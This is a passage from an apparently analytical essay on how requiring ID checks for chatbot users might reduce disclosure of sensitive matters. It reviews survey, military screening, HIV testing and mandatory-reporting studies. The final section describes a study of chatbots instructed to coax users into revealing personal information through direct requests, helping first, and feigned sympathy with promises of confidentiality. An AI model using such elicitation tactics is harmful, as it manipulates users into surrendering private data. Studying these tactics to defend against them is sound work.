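A later randomised comparison should make anyone cautious about a single value of d. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) sent a questionnaire by post to 324 men who had served in the US forces during the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It asked about sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat, mental health and sexual orientation. The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy. The least private version had a visible code on the questionnaire. The middle version had the code on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The most private version had no code on either, and each man posted a separate card to show that he had replied.

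| | Code on questionnaire | Code on envelope | Separate postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| Reported sexual abuse | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| Reported childhood physical abuse | 57% | 59% | 76% |
| Screened positive for PTSD | 85% | 77% | 76% |
| Screened positive for depression | 51% | 48% | 35% |
| Received disability benefits, by official record | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Said they received disability benefits | 75% | 71% | 59% |

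Disclosure didn't rise steadily with privacy, although the researchers expected it to. Nine of the 109 men in the least private group reported sexual abuse, compared with 23 of 109 in the middle group and nine of 106 in the most private group. For the least private version, d is therefore close to zero when measured against the most private group and about 60% when measured against the middle group. Among the disclosures, only this difference in sexual abuse was statistically significant, and with so many outcomes, one significant result could be luck.

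Murdoch and colleagues suggest that different kinds of men replied to each version. They could test this because they had printed a short code on every questionnaire that recorded facts such as age group and use of veterans' health care. Far too many people shared each code for it to identify anyone. Only 33% of the men who replied in the postcard group had made a mental health visit in the previous year, compared with 65% in the envelope group. The lower rate of depression among the postcard men may therefore be due more to which men replied than to how honest they were. A count limited to chatbot users who accept an ID check would have the same problem.

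The PTSD and combat results were highest in the least private group, though not by a statistically significant margin. Another possible explanation is that some of these men wanted their symptoms on record, since the questionnaires came on a veterans' hospital's letterhead and all of the men had applied for benefits that depend on having PTSD. Identification need not reduce every kind of disclosure, because identified people have a reason to report information that could benefit them as well as to hide information that could harm them. Soldiers, by contrast, have a reason to hide symptoms when a screening questionnaire could keep them from deploying or being promoted.

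### Are the extra admissions true?

The assumption that more admissions mean more honesty has usually held when researchers have checked it for changes of survey mode. Gnambs and Kaspar describe a study by Kreuter and colleagues that compared students' reports of poor grades with university records and found less underreporting on the web than by telephone. In a study by Hewett and colleagues, reports of risky sex predicted actual infections better when people answered a computer with recorded audio than when they answered an interviewer. In a study by van Griensven and colleagues, biological tests for drug use also indicated that people reported more accurately on computers than on paper.

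The evidence on anonymity is more divided. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues ran three experiments in which they could check what students reported, including the websites they had visited and the sweets they had eaten. Gnambs and Kaspar summarise the research as showing that anonymity tends to increase reports of undesirable behaviour but makes those reports less accurate, as satisficing theory would predict.

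Krumpal's equation, A = T + b + e, shows how this result and that of Ong and Weiss can both be right. Anonymity can shrink the bias, b, while enlarging the random error, e, and which effect is larger depends on how much people want to hide. In an invented example, a man who has 20 drinks a week understates this by 8 on average when he is named, with a random error of about 3. When he is anonymous, he understates it by 2, with a random error of 6. His typical error is the square root of b² + e², which is 8.5 drinks when named and 6.3 when anonymous. If he is instead counting sweets and has nothing to hide, the bias is zero either way, and his typical error doubles from 3 to 6 when he becomes anonymous. The experiments by Lelkes and colleagues resemble this second case. They were small, their subjects were students, and little depended on the answers. They are good evidence that anonymity can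 make people careless, but weak evidence that it makes them less truthful about crimes or relapses.

One answer in the veterans' trial can be checked against a record, and the result slightly supports Lelkes and colleagues. In every group, fewer men said they received disability benefits than actually did. The shortfall was 21 percentage points in the most private group and 15 in the least private. With about 60 men in each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

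False confessions are a more serious worry than careless ones. The admission rates in Ong and Weiss, 74% when anonymous and 25% when named, cover only students who had cheated, so they don't measure how many innocent students claimed to have cheated. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues point out the same gap in the studies where the truth was known, which count only false denials. How much this matters depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose half of 10,000 students have cheated and nobody confesses falsely when named. Anonymity then reduces the number of false denials from 3,750 to 1,300. False confessions would cancel out that gain only if 49% of the innocent students made them, which is implausible. If only 5% have cheated, anonymity removes 245 false denials, and false confessions by 2.6% of the innocent students would cancel out the gain.

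People who type threats as a joke can easily outnumber those who mean them, so the argument that identification would spare reviewers false alarms is strongest when a provider is looking for users who intend to kill someone. The argument doesn't extend to the nurse, because few people ask about a safe dose by pretending to have relapsed, and other people's lies don't make the assistant's advice to her any worse.

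### Promises of confidentiality

Providers that ask for ID also promise to protect it. Survey organisations have made similar promises for decades, and their results suggest that better wording will do little to restore candor. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experiments and found that stronger assurances had a slight benefit for sensitive questions but no general benefit.

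Elaborate promises of confidentiality can backfire, as seems to have happened in several experiments that Mayer (2002) reviews in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*. Reamer found in 1979 that spoken guarantees may have made people more apprehensive and did not improve the quality of their answers. Frey found in 1986 that reminding people about confidentiality during a telephone survey led more of them to refuse questions, with a significant increase for income. People seem to take a long assurance as a sign that sensitive questions are coming. In experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz on harmless topics, people who received longer assurances were more likely to expect embarrassing questions.

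In 1978 Singer reported the experiment that most resembles an ID check. Asking respondents to sign a consent form reduced the response rate, and those who refused to sign were also more likely to refuse individual questions. Singer recommended asking for the signature at the end of the interview, so that it would not affect the answers. An AI provider cannot follow that advice exactly, but it can choose when to ask for ID. A check at sign-up comes before the user has said anything, while a check triggered by a particular conversation comes just after she has said something she may regret, and she could learn from it which subjects to avoid.

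Promises also work only if people believe them. In a survey that Singer reported in 1984, almost three quarters of people thought a promise of confidentiality would make others more willing to cooperate. Of those who disagreed, 44% said this was because nothing guaranteed that the promise would be kept. Better-educated people were more likely both to say that a promise would matter and to doubt the promise. After a publicity campaign for a 1976 census in Camden, New Jersey, about three fifths of people recalled hearing that the law protected their answers, but they were no more likely to cooperate. The researchers suspected that they had asked the wrong question, because people can know about a promise without believing it.

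In another experiment that Mayer describes, Dillman and colleagues varied the wording on short census forms. Changes to the confidentiality assurance had no effect, but the sentence "Your response is required by law" significantly increased the number of completed forms. But the short form covers little that anyone would want to hide. People may well show a passport because they have to and still not mention their drug use afterwards, in which case a high completion rate for the ID check would be little evidence of how it affects disclosure.

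Warning people that they could be identified doesn't necessarily deter them either. In *Experimental studies of disclosure risk, disclosure harm, topic sensitivity, and survey participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues described imaginary surveys to web users and then ran a real postal survey. Specific information about the risk of disclosure did not change people's willingness to take part under normal conditions, but describing the possible harm did. This supports the idea that harm has to be vivid to deter people, so the effect of an ID check on disclosure may depend on what has been in the news.

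### From answering questions to volunteering

People in these experiments answered questions that someone else had chosen. A respondent who wants to hide her drug use has to lie by ticking "no" or leave a blank, which may look suspicious. Many people dislike doing either, which keeps some of them honest even when they are named. A chatbot user who decides not to mention opioids can type something else or close the window without anyone noticing. Staying silent is easier for her than for a survey respondent, so identity verification could prevent a larger share of disclosures than surveys suggest.

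The nurse also has much stronger reasons to speak, because the advice she gets could keep her alive. The veterans in the trial by Murdoch and colleagues received $10 or $20, and the cheats in Ong and Weiss's study had nothing obvious to gain from confessing. A large B can outweigh a considerable rise in p × C, which would make the loss of disclosure smaller than in surveys. These two differences have opposite effects, and which is larger probably varies by topic. Someone who urgently needs an answer about an overdose may ask whatever the service knows about him, while someone who would merely feel better for talking about an old theft can choose not to mention it.

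Survey respondents learn just before they answer that they are identifiable, so these experiments also cannot show whether chatbot users would forget an ID check after a few months.

These survey findings apply least well to threats against other people. The crimes in the meta-analysis by Gnambs and Kaspar, such as shoplifting, drunk driving and assault, had already happened, so a person who admitted to them risked punishment. A man thinking about poisoning his wife can still decide not to. If he reveals the plan, he risks being stopped as well as punished, and he may want to be stopped on some days but not on others.

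## Screening, clinics and reporting laws: when the answer goes on a named record

Soldiers, clinic patients and people in therapy can sometimes lose a job, a child or their freedom over what they say, a risk few survey respondents face. Their answers also usually go on a record under their name. In research outside AI, their situation is the closest to the nurse's after an ID check, when one company would know both her relapse and her legal name.

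### Soldiers coming home

The US Army requires soldiers returning from a deployment to complete a Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which includes questions about depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts. A clinician goes over the answers with each soldier in person, and the answers become part of the soldier's medical record. In 2008, Warner and colleagues invited 2,500 members of an infantry brigade leaving Iraq to answer the same questions again anonymously, and 1,712 did. The table combines figures from *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* (Psychiatric News) and *Response bias, weighting adjustments, and design effects in the Army Study* (Kessler, Heeringa and colleagues, 2013).

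| Reported | Named form | Anonymous survey | Share lost (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 74% |
| Depression | 1.9% | 7.0% | 73% |
| PTSD | 3.3% | 7.7% | 57% |
| Depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% | 65% |
| Concern about losing control or hurting someone | 3.4% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Concern about conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 37% |

These figures suggest that about three quarters of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts did not report them on the Army's screening form. Family conflict, which is awkward to admit but seldom ends a career, was the least underreported problem.

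The two sets of answers don't come from exactly the same people, because 788 of the invited soldiers didn't answer the anonymous survey. Soldiers with problems may have been more willing to fill it in. But even if none of the 788 had suicidal thoughts, the anonymous rate among everyone invited would be 3.2%, and d would still be 63%. If none of them had depression or PTSD, d for those conditions would be 49%.

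Only about a fifth of soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering the routine form truthfully, so relying on their own accounts would have given a much lower estimate of underreporting. A poll asking chatbot users whether an ID check would make them hold back could understate the loss of disclosure in the same way.

Soldiers also deny mental health care that is already on their military records. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, studied US troops who deployed to Afghanistan. The military's database held a completed pre-deployment form and a mental health diagnosis from the previous year for 465 of them. The form asked whether they had sought mental health care in that year, and only 48% answered yes. Some of the others may have answered in good faith, since the diagnoses included attention-deficit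 disorders, which a soldier might not count. The study also leaves out anyone whose honest answer kept them from deploying. Still, it compares the soldiers' answers with medical records, not with anonymous surveys, so exaggeration by anonymous respondents cannot explain the gap.

According to Psychiatric News, the soldiers feared for their careers and their standing with superiors and comrades, and many believed that admitting to problems would delay the trip home, although this was never official Army policy. Their fears had some basis, since military clinicians must report a patient who may harm himself, other people or the mission, according to the Military Health System's *What Providers Need to Know about Confidentiality and Mental Health*. But soldiers seem to have expected worse consequences than usually followed. Of the 11,179 people whose forms Nevin examined, clinicians referred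 only 31 for a relevant problem. RAND Corporation researchers later concluded that seeking treatment posed no risk for the vast majority of those who did so, Task & Purpose reported.

A named form lets a clinician help the soldiers who disclose suicidal thoughts. At the rates above, 47 soldiers in a brigade of 1,000 would disclose them anonymously, and nobody would know which soldiers to help. Only 12 would do so on a named form, but each would be face to face with a clinician who could help. Army screeners therefore have good reason to want names, even though far fewer soldiers disclose. An AI provider has less reason, because an assistant can reply to someone in danger without knowing who they are.

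### When researchers take names and promise silence

In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) tested whether being named is enough on its own to silence people. They surveyed British forces in Iraq, handing out two versions of a questionnaire alternately. The 315 people who completed the first version gave no identifying details, while the 296 who completed the second gave their name, date of birth, service number and home address. The researchers told everyone that they would not pass identifiable information to anyone, including commanders, or refer anyone for care. Only one of the 612 people approached did not complete the survey, so dropouts cannot explain the results.

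| | Named | Anonymous | d | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% | 65% | Yes |
| Milder PTSD symptoms | 2.4% | 5.8% | 59% | Yes |
| Common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety | 18.1% | 22.9% | 21% | No |
| Agreed that seeking help would make them look weak | 34.2% | 46.6% | 27% | Yes |
| Agreed that it would affect their career | 41.1% | 41.8% | 2% | No |

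The 65% figure for PTSD matches the American figure for depression or PTSD, but it is based on five people in one group and 15 in the other, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 87%. The result for common mental disorders includes 121 people and is more reliable, though it is still consistent with anything from a 9% gain in disclosure to a 43% loss. Fear and colleagues also tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The evidence therefore suggests that people disclose less when they give their name under a promise of confidentiality, but the drop is probably smaller than on the US Army's form.

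Fear and colleagues were puzzled that reports of PTSD differed when reports of common disorders did not, and suggested that troops may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness. The answers about stigma fit that explanation, since people who gave their names were less willing to say they would look weak but just as willing to say their careers would suffer. Giving a name may therefore increase embarrassment as well as the fear of being found out, and the inequality used so far accounts only for the fear.

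A much larger American project, Army STARRS, surveyed soldiers to learn about the causes of suicide. Its researchers wanted names so that they could link answers to military records. In 30-minute group sessions, they explained the survey's security measures and guaranteed that the Army would never receive the identifying information. Soldiers agreed to take the survey and then decided separately whether to identify themselves. Between 21% and 31% of respondents in its three surveys chose not to identify themselves.

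Kessler and colleagues found that soldiers who gave their names reported recent mental disorders at least as often as those who chose anonymity, even though soldiers with the most to hide might be expected to choose it. Among new soldiers, 17.6% of those who gave their names reported a disorder, compared with 15.5% of those who did not. The figures were 13.2% and 13.1% in the survey of the wider Army, and 14.3% and 13.1% among troops about to deploy.

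This is encouraging evidence about soldiers who were willing to be named, but much weaker evidence about compulsory identification. Kessler and colleagues thought that the soldiers who declined would probably have skipped the survey or understated their problems without the option of anonymity. If all of them had skipped it, the three surveys would have lost about 20% to 31% of their reports of mental disorder, even though the rates among the remaining soldiers would have looked normal.

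Differences in what soldiers expected to happen next probably explain much of the gap between these studies. The p in the inequality, the chance that someone links the words to the speaker, says nothing about whether that person will do anything. It helps to divide the expected cost into three parts:

expected cost = i × r × C

Here i is the chance that whoever sees the words will know who said them, r is the chance that this person will act on them or pass them on, and C is how much that would harm the speaker. All three are the speaker's own estimates. On the Army's own form, i was 100% and soldiers apparently thought r was high. Fear and colleagues and the STARRS researchers also had respondents' names, but they promised not to act on the answers or pass them on, so r was meant to be zero. An anonymous survey makes i zero, so r no longer matters.

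Suppose that for the nurse, i is 10% with an email account and r is 1%. Their product is 0.1%, the probability in the earlier example. An ID check raises i to 100% and the product to 1%, well above the 0.48% she will tolerate. She would then speak only if she believed r was below 0.48%, so the company would have to persuade her that it was less than half as likely to act on her words as she had thought.

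Two studies of suicidal thoughts tested whether r has an effect of its own. Anestis and Green asked 789 members of the US National Guard about current suicidal thoughts twice. The soldiers knew that one set of answers could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff and that the other would not be reported to those staff. *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) reports that 9.4% disclosed suicidal thoughts when their answers could not lead to a referral and 6.0% did when they could, a relative drop of 36%.

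The totals do not show how many soldiers answered inconsistently. About 46 disclosed suicidal thoughts only when their answers could not lead to a referral, and about 18 did so only when a referral was possible. Some of those 18 may have wanted help. Others may have answered differently because the measures were worded differently and always came in the same order.

Vannoy, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening*, compared three conditions among soldiers attending a health reassessment. On an anonymous questionnaire, 5.1% reported suicidal thoughts. On a research questionnaire that the researchers could link to the soldier's health assessment, 3.0% did. In the assessment itself, a spoken interview with a clinician, 0.9% did. Linking the answers to a person therefore reduced the disclosure rate by 41%, and the official interview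 reduced it by 70% compared with the linked questionnaire.

Fear of consequences does not explain all of that 70%. The interview also required soldiers to answer aloud to another person, a problem researchers have since tried to reduce with a virtual interviewer. SPRC's *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* (2018) noted that the timing and wording of the questions differed too. But more than half of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously had told nobody about them, so many who avoided an official disclosure were probably not confiding in a friend or chaplain instead.

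### HIV tests without a name

In the 1980s, people could lose a job, health insurance or their family over an HIV test, and doctors had little treatment to offer. Some states let people take the test under a number instead of a name. When states introduced or removed that option, researchers could see how many people came in for testing, a step that comes before any disclosure.

Oregon's public clinics recorded clients' names in confidence until December 1986, when they began letting clients choose anonymous HIV testing instead. They tested 363 first-time clients in the three and a half months before the change and 1,250 in the same period after it. *Trial of anonymous versus confidential human immunodeficiency virus testing* (1988) reports a 50% increase, which does not fit its own counts, so the number of infections found, which rose from 36 to 85, is a safer measure. Testing did not jump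 similarly in California or Colorado.

Of all the Oregon clients, 29% said they would not have come without anonymity, compared with 48% of the gay men who turned out to be infected. The prospect of giving a name thus disproportionately put off the people who most needed the result. Clients may have somewhat overstated their need for anonymity, because 11% of those who said they needed it then chose to give their names.

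In September 1991, North Carolina restricted anonymous HIV testing to 18 of its 100 counties. Testing then rose by 64% in the counties that kept the option and by 44% in those that lost it. If testing would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups, the restriction reduced it by about 12% in the counties that lost the option. The gap was widest among teenagers and among African Americans and other non-white residents. Differences in AIDS publicity or in the number of repeat tests could explain some of the gap, and residents could still drive to a county that offered anonymous testing.

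South Carolina abolished anonymous HIV testing altogether. The ACLU, which was campaigning against name reporting, wrote that tests among men who have sex with men then fell by 51%, but that figure has no comparison state. Meyer, Garrison and colleagues, in *Comparison of Individuals Receiving Anonymous and Confidential Testing for HIV*, surveyed test sites in neighbouring states that offered anonymity and found that 75 South Carolinians had used them in a year, nine of whom were infected. That number is small, but switching to another chatbot is much easier than travelling to another state, so identity checks could displace more chatbot users.

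A separate dispute arose when states began requiring doctors and laboratories to give the health department the names of people who tested positive for HIV. CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* describes interviews in nine states during 1995 and 1996 with 2,370 people who were at risk but not known to be infected. The interviewers asked them how likely they were to get tested in the next year under different rules.

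| Rule | Likely to be tested |
|---|---|
| Anonymous test, no reporting | 84% |
| Named test, no reporting | 72% |
| Named test, infections reported by code | 73% |
| Named test, infections reported by name | 61% |

These answers separate i from r unusually well. Having to give the clinic their name put off 14% of those who would have taken an anonymous test. Reporting the name to the government put off a further 15% of those who remained. Reporting a code instead of a name had no measurable deterrent effect, which is encouraging for attribute proofs because they rely on the same idea.

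But these were predictions about hypothetical rules, and people's behaviour changed much less under real ones. Among people who had never been tested, 19% gave worry about name reporting as one reason, but only 2% called it the main one. Fear of a positive result was far more common. Only 19% of people in states with name reporting knew their state had it. The CDC also cited research in which introducing name reporting had no significant effect on the use of publicly funded testing programmes.

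New York began reporting HIV cases by name in June 2000 and kept anonymous testing available. *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter testing* (Rauscher, 2008) describes a study by Tesoriero and colleagues that found no decline in testing attributable to the law. They also interviewed 761 people at high risk. About one in four knew that the state reported positive results by name. Only 5% cited worry about this as a reason for avoiding or delaying a test, and one person called it the most important reason.

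These reassuring results apply best to rules that people don't notice. Under a reporting law, the laboratory files its paperwork after the patient has gone home, so the law barely changes the i or r that the patient has in mind. An ID check requires a passport before the user can continue, so it would work more like the removal of anonymous testing, which clients learned about at the clinic's front desk. Excluding the ACLU's figure, the effects of that removal ranged from about 12% in North Carolina to 29% in Oregon.

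Averages can also hide losses in small groups. Among untested men who have sex with men, 35% in name-reporting states gave fear of reporting as a reason for not testing, compared with 11% elsewhere. In six states that introduced name reporting, testing rose in four and fell in two. Among people who inject drugs, it fell by 15% in Louisiana and 34% in Michigan but rose by 19% in Nevada. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Still, a provider that reported only its total number of conversations would not notice if people like the nurse had stopped talking to its assistant.

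Tesoriero credited named reporting with greatly improving New York's ability to monitor its epidemic. Supporters had also hoped it would help health officials warn sexual partners and bring infected people into care sooner. Dennis Osmond, who led a large study of both outcomes, said that "our data showed no effect one way or the other", according to UCSF (1999).

Anonymity did not seem to keep people from treatment either. Bindman, Osmond and colleagues (1998), in *Multistate evaluation of anonymous HIV testing and access to medical care*, studied 835 people with AIDS in seven states. Those who had tested anonymously had spent an average of 918 days in HIV care before developing AIDS, compared with 531 days for those who had given their names. People who seek out anonymous tests may be more attentive to their health, and adjusting for income, insurance and symptoms can remove only part of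 that difference. But the result counts against the fear that people who withhold their names will not go on to get care.

### Promises with exceptions

A doctor always knows who the patient is, so research on medical confidentiality can vary the promise of privacy while the patient stays identified. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 teenagers at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions for danger, or did not mention it. Of those who heard no promise, 39% said they would be willing to discuss sex, drugs and their mental health with that doctor, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. Leaving out the promise therefore reduced the share willing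 to disclose by 7.5 percentage points, a relative fall of 16%.

The exceptions also reduced the share of teenagers who said they would return to the doctor, from 72% after an unconditional promise to 62%. The visit was imaginary, and teenagers with real secrets might act differently. But a doctor cannot honestly make an unconditional promise, because the law requires her to report some dangers, and neither can an AI provider that sometimes refers users to the police. Such a provider will lose some users if it explains its exceptions, but it will lose more trust if it leaves them vague and one becomes public.

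### When the listener has to report

American states require therapists and many other professionals to report child abuse. At the end of the 1980s, Maryland extended this duty to abuse that adult patients told psychiatrists they had committed. Berlin and colleagues, who treated sex offenders at Johns Hopkins University, compared their clinic's records from before and after the change.

Before the change, patients in treatment disclosed about 21 incidents of child sexual abuse a year, but afterwards they disclosed none. The number of abusers unknown to the authorities who came to the clinic voluntarily also fell, from about seven a year to zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the second drop, since a clinic that averages seven such patients a year would have none in only about one year in a thousand. Berlin concluded that the law had led to fewer abused children being identified and fewer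 offenders being treated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*.

The 100% value for d is the highest in this research. It makes sense because these patients had already given their names, so i did not change, while r rose from a small chance to a legal certainty and C was prison. But the study covers one clinic, with no similar clinic in another state for comparison, and its authors opposed the law. Therapists may also have caused some of the silence. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991), a critical article for prosecutors, describes a prominent Maryland psychiatrist who admitted to deliberately circumventing the reporting law. A therapist who warns patients what not to say will hear fewer disclosures, even if the patients would otherwise have made them.

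The duty to warn has a similar purpose but concerns future violence. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient threatens, and many states adopted some version of the rule.

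Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared changes in homicide rates across states, which had adopted laws on therapists' warnings at different times and in different forms. He estimated that laws making a warning mandatory increased homicides by 5%. He suggested that dangerous patients might avoid therapy or that therapists might avoid dangerous patients, but only the first explanation involves disclosure.

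The estimate seems implausibly large. It implies that therapy without a duty to warn had been preventing about one homicide in every 20, although most killers probably would never have seen a therapist. Homicide rates also rose and fell sharply with the crack cocaine trade in these decades, at different times in different states. Economists have since shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when laws start at different times and their effects change over the years. Edwards's result is a reason to doubt that mandatory warnings clearly save lives on balance, but it is weak evidence that they lead to more deaths.

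Victims can fear a report too. Lippy and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed more than 2,400 people who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it. Most of those whose disclosures had led to a report said it made their situation worse. Survivors have done nothing wrong, but a report can lead to retaliation from a partner or an investigation that threatens custody of their children. The survey probably makes the laws look worse than they are, because it leaves out people who no longer needed a hotline after a report helped them. It also gives no estimate of d, because all the respondents lived under such laws and there was no comparison group.

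These laws do protect some people. When a child tells a psychiatrist about abuse, a report can bring the child treatment, stop the abuser and protect other children, and Psychiatric Times observes that most psychiatrists probably accept the importance of reporting in such cases. Researchers who count lost disclosures rarely count these children. The two effects can be compared with a simple calculation. If a report protects a victim with probability R, and the same disclosure made in confidence protects one with probability K, a duty to report protects more people only when

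(1 − d) × R > K

Suppose that reports succeed 60% of the time and confidential treatment 20%. A duty to report is then worthwhile unless it silences more than two thirds of those who would have spoken. The share of abused children it silences may well be below that limit, although some will keep quiet to protect a parent. Among Berlin's patients the share was far above it, and because the duty produced no reports, it could not be justified however high the success rate of reports, R.

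The same law can therefore do good with one speaker and harm with another, and some legislatures have written laws that distinguish between them. *Child Abuse Reporting Laws* explains that some states limit the duty to professionals who have seen the child themselves, while others apply it however the professional learned of the abuse. The narrower rule still covers a child who comes for help, but lets an offender seek treatment without being reported. An AI provider could similarly refer users who threaten an identifiable person but not those who confess to something in the past. The nurse would then have little reason to fear a referral, even if the company had her passport.

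## Experiments in which the listener is a machine

A nurse can tell an assistant about her relapse without any person hearing it. She may keep asking about opioids after a company has seen her passport if people are open with machines mainly because they feel less embarrassed, but she may stop if her openness depends on feeling untraceable. Researchers have measured the effect of a machine listener fairly well, but none of their experiments varied how identifiable people were when they talked to the machine.

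### Believing that nobody is listening

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reported an experiment that kept the listener the same and changed what people believed about it. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked aloud about topics such as sleep, nodded at the answers and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled her, and told the others that a person in another room was watching them and choosing what she said. In both groups, a hidden operator ran some of the interviews and software ran the rest. The researchers told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity.

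| Score after the interview | Told it was automated | Told a person controlled it | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | Yes |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | Barely |
| Self-deception | 66.7 | 68.6 | No |

The paper reports that fear differed by 0.75 standard deviations, but its own means and test statistic imply about 0.4, a modest effect similar to the one on impression management. Whether a person or software actually ran the interview made no detectable difference to either score. People reacted to what they believed about the audience, as the theory of disclosure predicts, and that belief affected deliberate impression management more clearly than self-deception.

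These scores measure how people felt rather than what they revealed. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues note in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017) that a companion paper found people also disclosed more personal details when they thought the interviewer was automated. One participant who had heard about the people in the other room said they "would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there".

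Some participants did not believe what they were told about who controlled the interviewer. Gratch and colleagues excluded anyone who answered wrongly when asked about this, and their figures imply that this removed at least 64 of the 239 people. The exclusions may have made the two groups differ in more than belief. They also suggest that many users will not take in a provider's statement about who reads their conversations.

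An ID check triggered by a particular conversation may suggest to the user that someone is reading it, even though the check itself does not add a human observer. That impression could increase her embarrassment as well as her fear of being traced.

People seem to disclose less to a machine when it has a human-looking face. Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended questions from a computer with a voice but no face, an animated interviewer or a human being. Students disclosed most to the computer without a face, and the animated interviewer did not differ significantly from the human. An assistant that replies in text is closer to the faceless computer. People may also become more candid with a text system as they get used to it. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in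 which patients gave increasingly flattering answers to a virtual human over time, while those using a text system gave less flattering ones. A 20-minute experiment may therefore underestimate how much candor regular chatbot users could lose if they had to verify their identity.

### Rapport without a military record

Lucas and colleagues used a similar virtual interviewer with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Technical failures reduced the number analysed to 24. Each person answered questions about three symptoms of PTSD on the military's health form, which carried their name; on a computer checklist identified only by a code number; and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. The table shows the average number of symptoms they reported, out of three.

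| | On the military record | Under a code number |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Virtual interviewer | Not tested | 0.79 |

The 24 soldiers reported a total of six symptoms on the named form, eight on the coded checklist and 19 to the virtual interviewer. The interviewer's total was significantly higher than either of the others. The difference between six and eight was not significant, but with only 24 soldiers, the study could have detected only a very large effect of identifying them by name. The brigade survey, with 1,712 anonymous answers, is much better evidence on that question.

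The comparison in the right-hand column separates the effect of rapport from that of anonymity. The soldiers had the same protection on the coded checklist as with the virtual interviewer, so fear of the military record cannot explain the rise from eight symptoms to 19. Lucas and colleagues attribute the rise to rapport, because the interviewer began with small talk, asked follow-up questions and responded with sympathy.

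Differences in wording could also explain the rise. The checklist asked about an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had caused nightmares or unwanted thoughts in the past month. The interviewer invited soldiers to talk about "any bad dreams" or thoughts that kept going through their heads, which is easier to say yes to. The people who coded the interviews counted one soldier as having an avoidance symptom for leaving situations early to get away from certain people, which plenty of healthy people do. The coded checklist also always came before the interview, so the soldiers had already thought about the questions.

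A second study removed the difference in wording but kept the order. Its 126 participants, all serving or former members of the forces, reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the coded checklist, or 13% fewer. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

Among the half of participants with the mildest symptoms on a separate written questionnaire, the averages were 0.53 and 0.17, a highly significant difference. The other half reported almost the same number in both conditions. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer can detect people whom ordinary screening misses. But some of this difference is probably a statistical artefact. People who understate their symptoms in writing are more likely to be placed in the mild half, so almost any other method would find more symptoms among them.

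Serving personnel reported far fewer symptoms than veterans (0.16 against 1.27), and the gap was not detectably smaller with the virtual interviewer. They may have been healthier, but they also still had military careers to protect. If that explains part of the gap, the virtual interviewer did little to reassure them.

After an ID check, the nurse would be talking to a friendly machine with her name on file, and the empty cell in the table is the closest match to that position. The Guard members' results offer a hint about it, because they were less protected than "anonymised" suggests. They had signed releases so that the researchers could obtain their official forms, and cameras recorded their interviews. They were promised confidentiality rather than anonymity, and they still reported 19 symptoms. A machine listener may therefore keep much of its advantage when people trust whoever holds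 their names. But the researchers had no power over these soldiers' careers, and the nurse may trust an AI company less than the soldiers trusted the researchers.

### What current chatbots draw out

Rapport can also lead people to reveal things they would be better off keeping private. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. Ordinary chatbots had no special instructions. Direct ones asked openly for personal information. A third type answered the user's request first and then asked. Reciprocal ones also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

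People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing personal. They disclosed the most to the direct chatbot and the one that helped first, and less to the reciprocal one, though still much more than to the ordinary one. The test statistic implies that the instructions account for about 43% of the variation in people's disclosure ranks, a very large effect. However, the effect of being asked may be larger than any effect of candor, because the ordinary chatbot rarely requested personal information. Assistants usually wait for the user to raise a subject, so the experiment is better evidence about what people disclose when asked than about what they volunteer.

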